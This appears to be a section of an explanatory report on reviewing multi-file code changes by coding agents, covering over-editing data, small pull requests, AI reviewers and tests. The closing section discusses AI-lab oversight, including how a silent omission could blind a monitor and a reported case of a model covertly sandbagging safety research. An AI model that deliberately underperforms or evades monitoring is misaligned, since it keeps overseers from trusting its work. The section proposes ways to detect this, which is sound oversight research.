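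### How much agents add to the reading

Agents' patches are longer than developers', but most of the extra lines are in test files. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* examined 6,728 successful patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Where a developer's fix changes 30 lines, an agent's would typically change about 70, with about 33 of them outside test files.

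The researchers checked which edits were necessary by undoing one block of changed lines at a time and rerunning the tests. They counted a block as extra if the tests still passed, and counted all edits to test files as extra because the benchmark ignores them. Of the extra edits, 61% were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments or formatting. SWE-bench's reference patches leave out the developers' tests, so the ratio of 2.33 may overstate how much more agents write.

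The extra tests take time to read, but they also save the reviewer some work. The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the tests already in the same files. A reviewer can also read a test to learn what the agent thought the code should do, which is often quicker than working it out from the code.

The unnecessary code is more troublesome. About 11% of the code blocks in an average agent's patch were unnecessary by this test, and 89% of those changed how the program behaves, for example by raising an error on inputs that used to work. Other files might depend on the behaviour that changed. Developers' patches had slightly more unnecessary blocks by the same test, but fewer by a stricter one that also compared the program's behaviour, so it isn't clear whose patches are worse.

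On larger tasks, code makes up more of the extra edits. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks in five languages, 58% of the extra edits were code and 26% were tests. These patches also contained about six times as many separate blocks. A reviewer of a large feature can't assume that the added length is mostly tests. The study included only patches that passed their benchmark's tests, so it shows what agents add to successful changes but not what they leave out of failed ones.

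### Would smaller pull requests help?

Bloomberg has tried asking agents for small changes. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches a program for minor problems, keeps a list of them, and fixes one per pull request. Over three months, one team received 39 of these pull requests and merged 32. The median pull request changed 37 lines in four files, and the team dealt with it in just over two hours. Four of the seven rejected pull requests were duplicates, created because someone reran the tool before the team had reviewed its earlier work.

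The trial shows that reviewers will accept a steady supply of small changes from an agent. It provides little evidence about coupled changes, because 26 of the 39 pull requests fixed violations of style and safety rules that an automatic checker had flagged. Such fixes are mostly repeated edits, in which a mistake in one file rarely affects another.

Splitting a coupled change can hide the interactions that a reviewer needs to see. Suppose a developer splits a 20-file change into four pull requests of five files each. The 20 files form 190 pairs, but only 40 of those pairs have both files in the same pull request. The other 150 are split across two. Four different people might review the pull requests, and each could correctly conclude that their part was fine even if the parts don't work together.

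Developers can divide some changes more safely. The shop's checkout could first add a second value to its messages, labelled "price_cents", and keep the old "price" in dollars. Developers could then move each program that reads the messages to the new label in its own pull request. The last pull request would remove the old label, and its reviewer would only have to check whether anything still reads "price". If developers had forgotten to move the report, it would have kept working correctly until the old label was removed. The drawback is that this method requires temporary code.

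Size limits also miss some of the riskiest changes. Bloomberg's team now automatically rejects any pull request from the tool that is over 100 lines, and 18% of the developers Newman and colleagues asked had used or seen a rule that blocks large or complex pull requests. But the edit that breaks the shop's report may be a single line in the checkout. When a company decides which changes can skip human review, it should consider how much other code relies on the code being changed, as well as the length of the change.

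### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI reviewers can read every pull request, and in Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse. But 54% said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. Developers who used AI for review also had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to seek help.

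No one appears to have published data on how often AI reviewers catch errors that span files. The nearest evidence is a study cited by Kamalı and colleagues, in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor issues but did not find a greater number of severe ones. If the same holds for multi-file changes, AI review will add comments about the code in the diff, but needed edits that are missing from it will still go unnoticed. In BOBA-Bench, agents judging whether code was correct did little better than chance.

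An AI reviewer that sees only the diff has the same disadvantage as a person. One that can search the repository could look for everything that reads "price" and check every result, however many there are. But it may miss the same things the author missed, especially if the same model wrote the code, and it can't search repositories it has no access to.

A detection rate alone wouldn't show whether an AI reviewer is useful. Suppose 10 of every 100 multi-file changes lack an edit, and the AI reviewer flags 60% of those and 20% of the complete ones. It would raise 6 correct warnings and 18 false ones. With three quarters of the warnings wrong, human reviewers might soon learn to dismiss them. Researchers should therefore also measure false alarms on complete changes, in the same experiment that would test human reviewers by removing edits.

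### Would better tests help?

A test can catch a missing edit even if nobody knows which file the edit belongs in. In the shop, a test could buy a mug for $19.99, run the monthly report and check that revenue is $19.99. If the report still reads prices as dollars, it shows $1,999.00 and the test fails. This is an end-to-end test, the kind GitHub relied on when it replaced its Copilot runtime piece by piece.

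Someone has to think of a path before they can write an end-to-end test for it. A team that has forgotten that the report depends on the checkout is unlikely to have a test that connects them. End-to-end tests are also slow, and testing across repositories requires a place where all the programs can run together. So developers usually write a few for the most important paths and rely on narrower tests elsewhere.

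Agents can easily write more tests, but an agent that misunderstands the request may build the same misunderstanding into its tests, as one did with Sentry's exception. The benchmark's tests are more independent because they come from the developers. In the over-editing study, these tests caught 77% of the planted bugs, and the agents' tests caught another 5%. Together, the two sets still missed more than one in six. Those bugs were also small errors in code that the tests already ran, and a missing edit in a file that no test runs is harder to catch.

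A sensible approach would be to have one person or agent write the end-to-end tests from the request, without seeing the patch. Reviewers could then focus on whether those tests cover every program that uses the changed data. There are fewer such programs to check than pairs of files, but checking them still requires someone who knows the system.

### Oversight inside AI laboratories

Models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, including code that helps train and monitor other models. A failure like the one in the shop's monthly report would matter much more there. Suppose an agent renames a label in the records of what models do, but a monitoring program still searches for the old label. The program would run without an error and report no incidents, just as it would if every model were behaving well.

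Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull request reviews and sandboxes (closed environments for running code) among the measures that can block a harmful action by a model, and treats monitoring after the event separately. Review is a much weaker defence against a missing line than against a harmful line that the reviewer recognises.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

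Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. If they are right that the safety comes mostly from models' limited capabilities, monitoring and review will have to do more as models improve. No laboratory appears to have published how often its reviewers notice a missing edit, so outsiders can't tell whether those reviewers are ready to do more.

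Some omissions may also be deliberate. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done poorer work on some safety research. A reviewer can't tell from the diff whether an agent forgot a file or chose to leave it alone, because the file is unchanged either way.

The trajectory gives reviewers more evidence. If the agent wrote that the monitoring program needed an edit and then didn't make it, someone should find out why. Even this doesn't prove intent, since Gemini 3.8 Flash often left known work undone on ordinary WideSWE tasks. If the agent never opened the file, it may not have known about the file or may have avoided looking at it. If it inspected the right code and wrongly declared it correct, it could have made an honest mistake.

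A laboratory can learn more from many tasks than from one. It could give a model matched tasks that differ only in their apparent purpose, then compare how often it leaves out a necessary edit. Honest mistakes should be about equally common in both groups. Detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20% with the usual 80% probability would take about 200 tasks in each group. A few deliberate omissions would also be hard to find among honest ones, since even the best agent on WideSWE missed a necessary place in about a fifth of the tasks.

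Some checks work whatever the cause. After any change that could affect a monitoring program, staff could feed it a record of behaviour that it should flag and confirm that it does. The model that wrote the change shouldn't write this check or be able to alter it.
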